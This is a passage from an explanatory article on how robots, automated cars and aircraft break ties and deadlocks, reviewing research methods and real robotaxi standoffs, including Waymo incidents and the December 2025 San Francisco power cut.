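The robot and the person started 6.1 m apart and closed the gap at about 1.8 m/s, so they would have met after 3.4 seconds. An attention of 6 or even 20 would have produced a response too slowly. Cathcart and colleagues made attention rise steeply as the distance shrinks. In their formula, it passes 5 when an oncoming person is about 9.4 m away and rises toward 134 at 6.1 m. The neutral state must therefore have become unstable almost as soon as each trial began.

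The drawback of strong attention is that it makes the robot harder to sway. With the same settings and an attention of 10, a robot that has fully committed to one side will change sides if the person heads more than about 10 degrees towards that side. At an attention of 20, the person has to head more than about 36 degrees towards it.

### Trials with people

The researchers ran 90 head-on trials with a wheeled robot and a human participant. The robot had no bias, a left bias or a right bias, and they told the person to walk straight, bear left or bear right. They ran each of the nine combinations five times at each of two settings for how sharply the robot turned.

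In all 30 trials without a bias, the robot picked a side and got past the person. When the person walked straight at the robot, it went left about as often as right. When its bias conflicted with the person's choice, it first followed the bias and then switched. Turning 45 degrees instead of 30 kept the robot further from the person but made its path at least 4% longer on average.

Cathcart and colleagues also tested the robot with two people at once in a range of crossings. It went round both people when they walked towards it close together, and between them when they were further apart.

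"Deadlock" in this work means indecision about which side to pass on. The robot drove at a constant speed, so it would have hit the person if it had stayed neutral. A motion-capture system tracked everyone's position, and in the head-on trials the person followed a fixed instruction. The trials are good evidence that the robot chooses a side, but they don't test what happens when the robot and the person both keep adapting. The equation also does not guarantee safety, so *Socially-Aware Opinion-Based Navigation with Oval Limit Cycles* (2024) adds a field around each person that repels the robot.

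Alghamdi and Park have since applied the idea to deciding who goes first. In their simulations, each robot has an opinion of every possible order through a narrow corridor (two orders for two robots, six for three and 24 for four). Its opinion of an order improves when the other robots move as if they were following it. The robot then picks an order at random, with better odds for those it has a higher opinion of.

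In at least 40 trials of each layout, the robots got through close to 100% of the time, even when each robot paid attention to only one other at a time. In one layout with three robots, the one nearest to the corridor went first 28% of the time when none had an initial preference. When the researchers made the robots favour the closest robot, it went first every time. A small lead can settle the order if all the robots are set in advance to favour the closest one.

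These results come from simulations in which the robots knew each other's destinations and shared the same precomputed paths. Alghamdi and Park plan to test the method with people.

### Letting one vehicle go first

Other methods leave the planner unchanged and break the tie only after a deadlock occurs. The simplest method is to break it at random. In *Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersection*, up to four simulated cars normally follow priority rules, such as giving way to a car on the left. When there is a car on every arm of the crossing, that rule gives none of them priority. If a car detects a deadlock and estimates that it has priority, or if it already detected a deadlock a moment earlier, it sets off with probability 0.25.

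If two cars do this independently, exactly one of them starts in 37.5% of rounds and both start in 6%. With four cars, exactly one starts in 42% of rounds, the most any fixed probability can achieve, but two or more start together in 26%. The cars would need to detect a simultaneous start quickly, because the controller sets an acceleration of 10 m/s², which takes a car to 36 km/h in a second.

*A-DRIVE* is gentler because the first move is to reverse, not to go. It gives each vehicle a waiting time:

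waiting time = *a* × (cost of yielding) + random number

Here *a* is a scale factor, and the cost is higher if the vehicle is far from a passing place or has traffic behind it. A vehicle starts to back up when its waiting time ends. Suppose the cost adds one second for every 10 m to the passing place and five seconds for a car behind, and the random number is at most two seconds. A car 10 m from a passing place with nobody behind it backs up after 1 to 3 seconds. A car 40 m away with another car behind it would wait at least 9 seconds, so the first car backs up before then and lets it through.

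If the costs are equal, only the random numbers differ. When each car takes half a second to notice that the other is reversing, both start to reverse in about 44% of encounters, which wastes time but is unlikely to hurt anyone. Cars with a radio link avoid this by exchanging their costs and random numbers before they move.

The simulations in *A-DRIVE* measured delays instead of success rates. On a single-track stretch of 10 to 100 m, with 200 to 800 vehicles an hour in each direction, its method led to shorter delays than a rule that always gives one direction priority. The difference was small in light traffic, but in heavy traffic the fixed rule could make vehicles on the lower-priority side wait or back up repeatedly.

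In Sun and colleagues' method, each robot plans as if all the robots were playing a cooperative game. It works out a joint plan for itself and its nearest neighbours, assuming that they weigh distance, effort and safety as it does. It carries out the first step of its own part and then plans again. In one simulation, a robot came out at a T-shaped junction, detected another one approaching and moved back to let it through, although nobody had programmed it to do so.

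The imagined plans may still conflict, especially if identical robots start from symmetrical positions, so the researchers give the robots randomly chosen characteristics. If a deadlock occurs anyway, the simulation picks one robot at random and changes how it plans. The robot may get a larger safety distance, which changes how readily it yields or cuts in. Or it may plan as if the others' goals were their current positions, so it predicts that they will stay put and goes ahead.

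The method succeeded in all 20 trials in a narrow hallway and in 19 of 20 at a T-junction. A standard method called ORCA, in which each robot does half the work of avoiding a collision, succeeded in 14 of 20 in the hallway and 11 of 20 at the T-junction. All the failures were timeouts, not collisions. With so few trials, the method's true success rate in the hallway could be as low as about 84%. Two real robots would also have nobody to pick one of them at random.

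*Deadlock-free, Safe, and Decentralized Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (Chandra, Zinage and colleagues, 2023) describes a controller that tries to prevent the deadlock from forming. When two people reach a doorway together, one usually slows down just enough for the other to go first. The controller does the same by changing the robots' speeds as little as possible while they are still approaching. Chandra and colleagues tested it at doorways, in hallways and at corridor crossings, in simulation and on real robots that included small racing cars and Spot, a four-legged robot. They report that the robots got through at the same rate as people do.

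If the robots' speeds are exactly equal, the controller briefly hands over to a central auction, in which the robots bid for their place in the order. Chandra and colleagues say that exact ties are rare. A near-tie may cause more trouble than an exact tie, because two robots with slightly inaccurate sensors could disagree about which is faster, and neither would trigger an auction.

The methods differ a good deal in what a robot has to know about the others:

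| Method | What it must know about the others | What breaks an exact tie |
|---|---|---|
| Grover and colleagues | Position, speed and goal | A shared direction of rotation |
| Cathcart and colleagues | Position and heading | Noise |
| Alghamdi and Park | Position, speed and goal | A random choice between orders |
| *Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersection* | Position, speed and intended turn | A random start |
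| *A-DRIVE*, without radio | Whether they are moving | A random wait |
| Sun and colleagues | Position, speed and goal | A change to one robot, chosen at random |
| Chandra and colleagues | Position and speed | A central auction |

A car's destination is usually easy to guess on a single-track road. A person's destination is harder to guess in a hallway, so methods that rely on knowing it are less convincing there.

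### Learning to negotiate

Engineers can let a program learn a tie-breaking rule by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning, instead of writing the rule themselves. Killing, Villaflor and Dolan did this in *Learning to Robustly Negotiate Bi-Directional Lane Usage in High-Conflict Driving Scenarios* (2021). Two simulated cars met on a street where both needed the same stretch of road. Neither had priority, they could not exchange messages, and neither knew how cooperative the other was. The trained cars got through more than 99% of the time.

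That is impressive for a simulation, but a delivery van that had ten such encounters a day and failed in 1% of them would still fail about once every ten days. The result also depends on whether real drivers behave like the simulated ones. *Reinforcement Learning based Negotiation-aware Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) tested a learned planner on a real vehicle in a narrow lane. In simulation, the vehicle hesitated less and finished sooner with this planner than with one that always planned the same distance into the future.

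In Müller's 2025 warehouse simulations, robots that learned how to act did better than rule-based robots in complex, congested spaces, particularly when the learning robots trained together and then acted separately. Where there was plenty of room, the rule-based robots did about as well and needed less computing power.

Some recent systems have cars negotiate in words. *Towards Interactive and Learnable Cooperative Driving Automation* (2024) uses a language model as a coordinator that takes the traffic rules and a description of the scene and suggests who should go first. This raised the success rate at merges and intersections, but some conflicts remained, which the paper calls unacceptable for real traffic. In *CoLMDriver* (2025), the cars' language models exchange messages. Each is instructed to reach a consensus with the others, and the outcome guides the model that tells the car to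 stop, slow down, speed up or carry on. Whether the cars get more than one round of messages probably matters, as it does for the language models at the philosophers' table.

### Aircraft that block each other

An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, but two aircraft can still get in each other's way while moving. In tests of automatic collision avoidance, the Netherlands Aerospace Centre saw two aircraft on crossing paths turn away from each other and then fly side by side for a long time. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding Deadlocks Is Not Enough*, call this blocking, which is a livelock that eventually ends.

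In their model, each aircraft flies towards its target at a constant speed and uses a safety filter much like the one that stopped the two wheeled robots. If the course is unsafe, the filter turns the aircraft by the smallest angle that makes it safe. Suppose A and B are flying roughly north, with A on the left and B on the right. A's target is to the north-east and B's is to the north-west. The smallest safe turn is left for A and right for B, so both end up flying due north and neither can cross the other's path.

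The two aircraft stay side by side until one of them has its target directly beyond the other. Flying on would no longer bring it closer to its target, so it turns to go round the other aircraft. If the nearer target is 10 km further north and the aircraft fly at 100 m/s, they will be stuck side by side for about 100 seconds.

Blocking is much more likely than deadlock. Qi and colleagues assume that the other aircraft is at the minimum safe distance, equally likely to be in any direction and equally likely to prefer any course. It is in the way if it is anywhere in the half of the circle ahead, which has a probability of 1/2. Its preferred course must also fall within the quarter of all directions that mirrors the first aircraft's, which has a probability of 1/4. Blocking therefore has a probability of 1/8. Deadlock has a probability of zero because the two aircraft and their targets would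 all have to be exactly in line.

The 1/8 figure is not an estimate for real airspace, where aircraft follow routes. But the comparison suggests that research on exact deadlocks misses a more common problem. Qi and colleagues found the same behaviour with two other common types of avoidance controller, and expect it in other settings. Two cars that want to swap lanes while driving at the same speed could have a similar problem.

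Their solution is for one aircraft to aim temporarily at the other's current position. The safety filter still prevents a collision, but it now steers the first aircraft round the other instead of alongside it. To decide which aircraft does this, each estimates how long it would take both to reach their targets if A gave way, if B gave way, or if both carried on. Both then follow the quickest option. If an aircraft does not know where the other is going, it first moves away a little, so that the other turns back towards its target and shows where it is heading.

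In 100 simulated encounters, with targets chosen to make blocking likely, this method cut the average flight time by 21.3% compared with waiting for the blocking to end. A fixed rule about who gives way cut it by 16.7%, so most of the benefit comes from having any agreed order.

### Can a robot avoid the side-stepping dance?

Two pedestrians who keep stepping to the same side also block each other, and a delivery robot and a person could do the same. In *Can a mobile robot learn from a pedestrian model*, Siebinga and Abbink (2025) trained a robot to avoid this through thousands of encounters with a simulated pedestrian. The simulation used Siebinga's earlier model, in which people change their plan when they perceive too high a risk of collision.

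One study compared three robots. The first followed a standard formula in which people and robots repel each other. The second learned to reach the far end without a collision. The third learned the same task but also lost points whenever the simulated pedestrian perceived a risk. Each robot met the pedestrian 200 times in the final test, and both reached the other end safely in all 600 encounters.

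The robots differed in how much the pedestrian had to adjust. The first kept to the middle until it got close, and the pedestrian nearly always had to change plan. The second moved to one side as early as possible, which lowered the perceived risk. The third stayed in the middle a little longer and then turned visibly away from the pedestrian, who hardly had to do anything to avoid it. This robot had learned that the pedestrian model takes into account where others are heading.

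The perfect success rate is weak evidence about side-stepping, because even the untrained robot succeeded every time. The tests also varied the starting positions and the pedestrian's tolerance for risk, and such differences had prevented side-stepping in Siebinga's earlier simulations. The more useful finding is that a robot can learn to make its intentions clear if it is rewarded for not worrying people.

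Nobody has yet validated the pedestrian model against human behaviour, so it is unknown whether this works on real people. The simulated robot also had perfect information about the pedestrian. Both trained robots swerved a little before the pedestrian was close enough to matter, which might confuse a real person.

### What if both robots use the same rule?

A robot that can get past people may still get stuck when it meets a copy of itself. The symmetry proof shows that two identical agents in identical situations will keep doing the same thing as each other unless they use randomness. Whether that is a problem depends on their goals.

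When two robots running the same program meet head-on, a fixed rule such as "keep right" can work because both need to do the same thing. A shared rule such as "go if the other is waiting" fails at a crossing, where one robot has to go while the other waits.

Qi and colleagues show both outcomes with aircraft that each have a preferred direction for going round another when the two directions are equally good. If the preferences are opposite and everything is exactly in line, the aircraft keep reversing course and make no progress. If both prefer the same direction, they get past each other, unless they are heading for the same target, in which case they circle it forever.

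The opinion equation should also cope with a copy of itself in a head-on meeting. Suppose that each robot could read the other's opinion directly, and call the opinions *z*<sub>1</sub> and *z*<sub>2</sub>. For small opinions, the equation then gives:

- rate of change of (*z*<sub>1</sub> + *z*<sub>2</sub>) = (*u*(*α* + *γ*) − *d*)(*z*<sub>1</sub> + *z*<sub>2</sub>)
- rate of change of (*z*<sub>1</sub> − *z*<sub>2</sub>) = (*u*(*α* − *γ*) − *d*)(*z*<sub>1</sub> − *z*<sub>2</sub>)

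In the trials with people, *γ* was 3 and *α* was 0.1. Even at an attention of 1, agreement grows at 2.6 per second while disagreement shrinks at 3.4, so the two robots should end up both preferring their own left or both preferring their own right. This calculation is not in the paper, and it ignores the time a robot needs to notice that the other has turned. If this delay is long, each robot could respond to a choice that the other has already abandoned, as pedestrians do.

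At a crossing, two agents can break the tie by choosing independently at random or by using a visible difference, such as who is on the right. In the method of Qi and colleagues, both aircraft instead calculate who gives way. They use the same formula, because they may block each other again if they both start the same manoeuvre at the same time. A fixed rule, such as "right has priority", settles exact ties.

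That works if both aircraft reach the same answer. Suppose it would take 60.0 seconds if A gave way and 60.2 if B did. If their estimates were off by half a second in opposite directions, each could conclude that the other should give way, and both would fly on side by side. The fixed rule would not apply, because neither aircraft would have calculated an exact tie. The formula could treat any difference of less than, say, two seconds as a tie, but one aircraft might then calculate a difference of 1.9 seconds and the other 2.1, and they would disagree about whether there was a tie.

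## What has happened when automated vehicles met standoffs on real streets?

When robotaxis (driverless taxis) stop in a group, they often aren't deadlocked, because something other than each other is keeping them there. News reports and viral videos still call almost any such group a "standoff". A case counts as a mutual deadlock if each party would have moved on had the other gone first or got out of the way. If only one would have moved on, that party was stuck behind an obstruction.

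The test rules out several well-known incidents. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) describes Waymos that ran out of power while idling in holiday gridlock and then blocked traffic for hours. These don't count because a car with a flat battery can't move, whatever other drivers do. *Waymo Vehicle 'Standoff' in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness* (Zhou, 2025) mentions six Waymos that blocked the way to a freeway ramp in April 2024. Human drivers had to get out and move traffic cones to get past, but the robotaxis were not waiting for those drivers. California ordered Waymo off its freeways in November 2026 after encounters in construction zones, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). Those encounters don't count either, because they concern closed lanes.

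Two other incidents look more like standoffs, but neither clearly was one. On 6 November 2026, highway patrol officers were holding back freeway traffic so that someone could clear debris. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes how a Waymo edged towards a gap beside the patrol cars and hesitated. The officers then closed the gap, and the Waymo fell back into line. The car was not blocking the officers, so the blocking was not mutual. Motor1's *'The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won't Move'* describes a woman who sat behind two Waymos through ten green lights before she called 911. Two cars at the same green light have no obvious reason to yield to each other, so this does not count as a standoff without evidence of some other conflict.

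### How people misread a stop or a late start

Barry Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen studied 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos, mostly by enthusiasts who filmed self-driving cars from the back seat. One of their examples, from University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023), involves a family of four who want to cross a residential street where there is no pedestrian crossing:

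1. The car slows as it approaches. The two adults wave it on.
2. The car stops right beside them and stays there for 11 seconds. A human driver who stopped in response to a wave would be turning down the offer, so the family can reasonably conclude that it is their turn.
3. The family steps into the road, and the car starts to move. They jump back onto the pavement, and the person in the back seat rolls down the window and shouts, "Sorry, self-driving car!"

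For 11 seconds this was a deadlock, since the family was waiting for the car and the car had apparently stopped for the family. Then both set off at the same time. Brown's explanation is that the car did not understand the signals. The footage can't show why the car set off when it did, but its software may have predicted that the family would stay where they were, as they had until then.

A late start causes the same trouble at American four-way stops, where drivers are supposed to go in order of arrival. In Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars*, Brown describes self-driving cars that stop and then take a very long time to decide. They sometimes start at the same moment as another car, then stop again. The other driver cannot tell whether the self-driving car is going.

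A self-driving car's hesitation is most likely to cause a conflict when it lasts about as long as the other driver is willing to wait. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the other driver waits three seconds before concluding that the car is not going. If the car decides after one second, it goes first. If it decides after six, the other driver has already left. The two get in each other's way only if the car also takes about three seconds, which is long enough to look as if it is yielding but too short for the other driver to get away.

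Inside Autonomous Vehicles describes another video in which a self-driving car had the right of way at an intersection but let five other cars go first. The other drivers were not waiting for it, so this was not a deadlock. Each car that went probably made the next driver more confident that the self-driving car was giving way.

*Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads* (Brown, 2024) reports that the cars most often respond to anything unusual by stopping, much like the freezing robot problem. One trigger was a driver who was slow to enter a four-way stop. That would be mutual waiting only if the driver was holding back for the car, rather than merely being slow.

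Hannah Pelikan of Linköping University found similar confusion when she rode on self-driving shuttle buses and filmed them from several angles. When a shuttle suddenly halts, people nearby have to work out why. Stockholm University quotes her as saying that human interaction has no "time-out mode". A vehicle that stays put to be safe gives no response to people who are making room for it. Pelikan argues that it should accelerate quickly and take the opportunity.

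These studies show second by second how a misunderstanding unfolds, but not how often one happens, because the researchers chose which sequences to analyse in depth. The YouTube footage is from 2023 or earlier, so current cars may do better.

### Robotaxis that blocked each other

On 6 December 2025, three Waymos stopped on a dead-end street in San Francisco. Two had touched, and the third, coming the other way, had stopped in front of them. They were keeping people from leaving the street, according to KGO-TV's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco* (2025).

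Ahmed Banafa, a professor at San José State University who spoke to Zhou, blamed rigid rules that can leave automated vehicles hesitating when several of them meet. A simpler explanation is that the cars stopped because they had touched. Waymo told Zhou that two empty cars had made minor contact at low speed during a multi-point turn. According to InsideEVs' *'Causing "Waymo" Problems Than Necessary!:' Man Pulls Out Of San Francisco Garage*, a Waymo that detects abnormal force comes to a controlled stop while remote staff review its sensor data. The staff can suggest a route but cannot steer the car.

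The two touching cars do not clearly pass the test, because if one had vanished, the other would probably still have been waiting for that review. The third car does seem to have been stuck because of the other two, but it is unclear whether it was also in their way. Lack of space was part of the problem, because a technician had to move one car before another could start driving. Waymo's roadside team then drove the two cars involved in the contact back to the depot. The video shows only the aftermath, so nobody outside the company can check how the cars behaved before the contact.

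A November 2026 case in Austin, Texas, fits the test much better. Alvarez (2026) reports it in *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin*, based on posts by Chase Dowling, who was riding in a Cybercab, Tesla's driverless taxi. A Waymo turned right at a traffic light into the wrong lane and stopped nose to nose with the Cybercab. A second Waymo then came up behind the Cybercab.

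The Cybercab and the Waymo in front of it were blocking each other, as on a single-track road. One of them had to back up, and the Cybercab could not because another Waymo was behind it. Either the Waymo in front, which was in the wrong lane, could reverse, or the one behind could reverse to make room for the Cybercab to follow. Waymo could in principle have decided which of its two cars should move. Alvarez does not report whether it did, who intervened, or how the standoff ended, and photographs cannot show how long it lasted.

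An earlier video, from November 2024, may show the same kind of deadlock without a wrong turn. Zhou describes two Waymos stuck behind a delivery van in San Francisco while a third, apparently trying to pass the van from the other direction, had stopped with a fourth behind it. If the first two were also trying to pull out around the van, both pairs needed the same stretch of road and were blocking each other. Zhou does not say how this one ended either.

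Human drivers can end an encounter with an automated vehicle by giving way. Centro's *Waymo Robotaxi Tries to Cross 8 Lanes* (2026) describes a Waymo that inched out to turn left across eight lanes, crossed two of them, and then stopped in the road while its passengers screamed. Drivers coming from the left eventually stopped, which let the Waymo continue to the median. Although it was in their way, some of them were apparently still getting past, so this was a badly handled gap and not a deadlock.

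### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo recorded 1,593 stoppages in the affected area, according to *The Voice of San Francisco*'s report on a city hearing the following March. The data cover stops of at least two minutes (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Waymo told *The Voice of San Francisco* that only a little over 800 of its cars entered the area between noon and 11 p.m., an average of about two stoppages per car, although some accounts speak of more than 1,500 stalled cars.

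Waymo explains in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but occasionally ask a remote employee to confirm that they are making the safest choice. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. They sent so many requests at once that a backlog built up, and some cars waited too long for an answer.

Most of the time, the cars crossed at these signals without a long stop. Even if all 1,593 stoppages happened at dark signals, that would be about 19% of encounters if the 7,000 crossings exclude cars that first stopped for two minutes or more, and at most about 23% if they include those cars.

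How much of the waiting came from uncertainty about priority, and how much from the queue for an answer? A car's doubt started each request, but the queue determined how long the car then stood there. Suppose 20 employees are on duty and each answers one request a minute. At 15 requests a minute, hardly anyone waits. At 25, the backlog grows by five a minute, so after an hour 300 cars are waiting and a new request takes 15 minutes. A modest rise in the number of doubtful cars can therefore turn short pauses into very long ones. (These figures are only illustrative. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles nationwide, but not how many were working that evening.)

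The timing of the problems also suggests that the queue was to blame. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, told the hearing that its cars got through the early stages of the evening without many problems, though dark signals were just as ambiguous then as later. But Jain also blamed the system's "cautious approach" to those signals, and heavier traffic would have made each crossing harder as the evening went on. The best explanation is that caution led the cars to send the requests, and the backlog then caused most of the long stops. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, expressed a similar view in an interview with Fortune (2025), calling it an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

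An exact split would require knowing when each car stopped, when it requested help, and when it got an answer. Nobody has published these times. The two-minute threshold also skews the count by excluding shorter stops, such as a car that hesitated for 30 seconds over whose turn it was and then went. Waymo has not explained what the requests were for. They may have been to check whether the signal was dark, rather than who should go first.

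Most of these stoppages were not deadlocks, because a car that is waiting for a remote employee will stay put even at an empty crossing, and the drivers around it cannot free it by yielding. Some may have begun with a robotaxi and a human driver each waiting for the other, which led the robotaxi to request help. Others may have ended with cars blocking each other. In a commentary for Stanford CIS, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noted that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, so particular cars might have to move first. That is a deadlock if the blocked cars form a closed loop, but only a queue if one car at the front is holding up the rest.

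Waymo knew of 62 cars that people had to retrieve in person, according to KQED. Its roadside staff or tow trucks retrieved nearly all of them, and emergency workers moved two. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, put the number of retrievals at 63 or more, and found that Waymos had delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. A city dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with the company's hotline.

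Waymo has since given its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark intersections "more decisively", which should reduce the number of requests. The information does not help where a police officer takes over from the traffic lights, as happened at some intersections that night. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that Waymo issued a recall in November 2026 partly because its cars struggled at such intersections.

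### More assertive cars

Before the power cut, Waymo had been trying to make its cars drive more assertively. Bindley (2025), in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, writes that when a Waymo and another driver reached a stop sign at the same time, the Waymo used to wait for the other to go. If the other driver also waited, neither would move. Chris Ludwick, a senior director at Waymo, told Bindley that the company wanted its cars to be "confidently assertive". He said that overly passive cars disrupt traffic, and that Waymo needed the change to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco.

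Some of the new behaviour looks very human. Bindley describes a Waymo at a multilane four-way stop that set off alongside the car next to it to avoid waiting its turn. Road users in Athens used other vehicles as cover in much the same way.

The safety objection to assertive cars is that they rely more on predictions of what other people will do. Marc Schreiber told Bindley that when he used a crosswalk in front of a Waymo, it began to accelerate as soon as he was past its front. Starting that early saves a second or two if the pedestrian keeps walking, but leaves less room for error if he turns back. Another resident, Cossette Drossler, found the cars' earlier caution annoying but did not entirely trust them to judge when a risk was acceptable.

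The crossing game shows the same trade-off for two identical cars. If each goes with a probability of 20% instead of 2%, exactly one goes in 32% of encounters instead of 4%, but both go in 4% instead of 0.04%. Real cars can still brake, so few of these double starts would end in a crash, especially at a stop sign, where everyone is moving slowly. Assertiveness is harder to defend in faster traffic. Even there, the Waymo that crossed two lanes and then stopped would have done better to keep going, or to wait before entering the road.

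Waymo's safety record is reassuring, but it is not direct evidence against this objection. Alvarez cites the company's latest figures, which show 95% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 271 million miles. Those miles include driving from before and after the cars became more assertive. Serious crashes are also so rare that near misses could increase a good deal before the figure changed. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that a CNN investigation found close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. Blaming assertiveness for them would require evidence that they became more common after the change.

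### What the public data leave out

Public records mostly cover crashes, so a standoff without a crash may not appear in them. Waymo had reported more than 1,400 crashes to the federal road safety agency by November 2025, but Zhou notes that the data do not distinguish crashes with human drivers from crashes with other automated vehicles. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a Waymo in Palo Alto that stopped in a crosswalk to yield to a cyclist, who had entered against a red light and rode into the car's side. The crash might not have happened if the car had kept going. If the cyclist had also stopped, the two might have deadlocked, and there would have been no crash report.

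Companies have the missing records but seldom release them. Waymo at first refused to disclose the number of stoppages during the power cut, calling it a trade secret, and The Voice of San Francisco reports that a judge reprimanded the company for this. In January 2026 a Waymo representative would say only that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). At the March hearing, the company still declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic.

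The largest gap in the evidence is the number of encounters that ended smoothly. Waymo was giving about 450,000 paid rides a week by December 2025. If each ride included two near-ties, there would be 900,000 a week. If one in 10,000 of those ended in a standstill, there would be 90 standstills a week, most of which nobody would film. A few viral videos are therefore consistent with both a very low failure rate and far more deadlocks than anyone has reported. There is also no good figure for human drivers to compare with, because news outlets rarely report two people waving each other on for 20 seconds.
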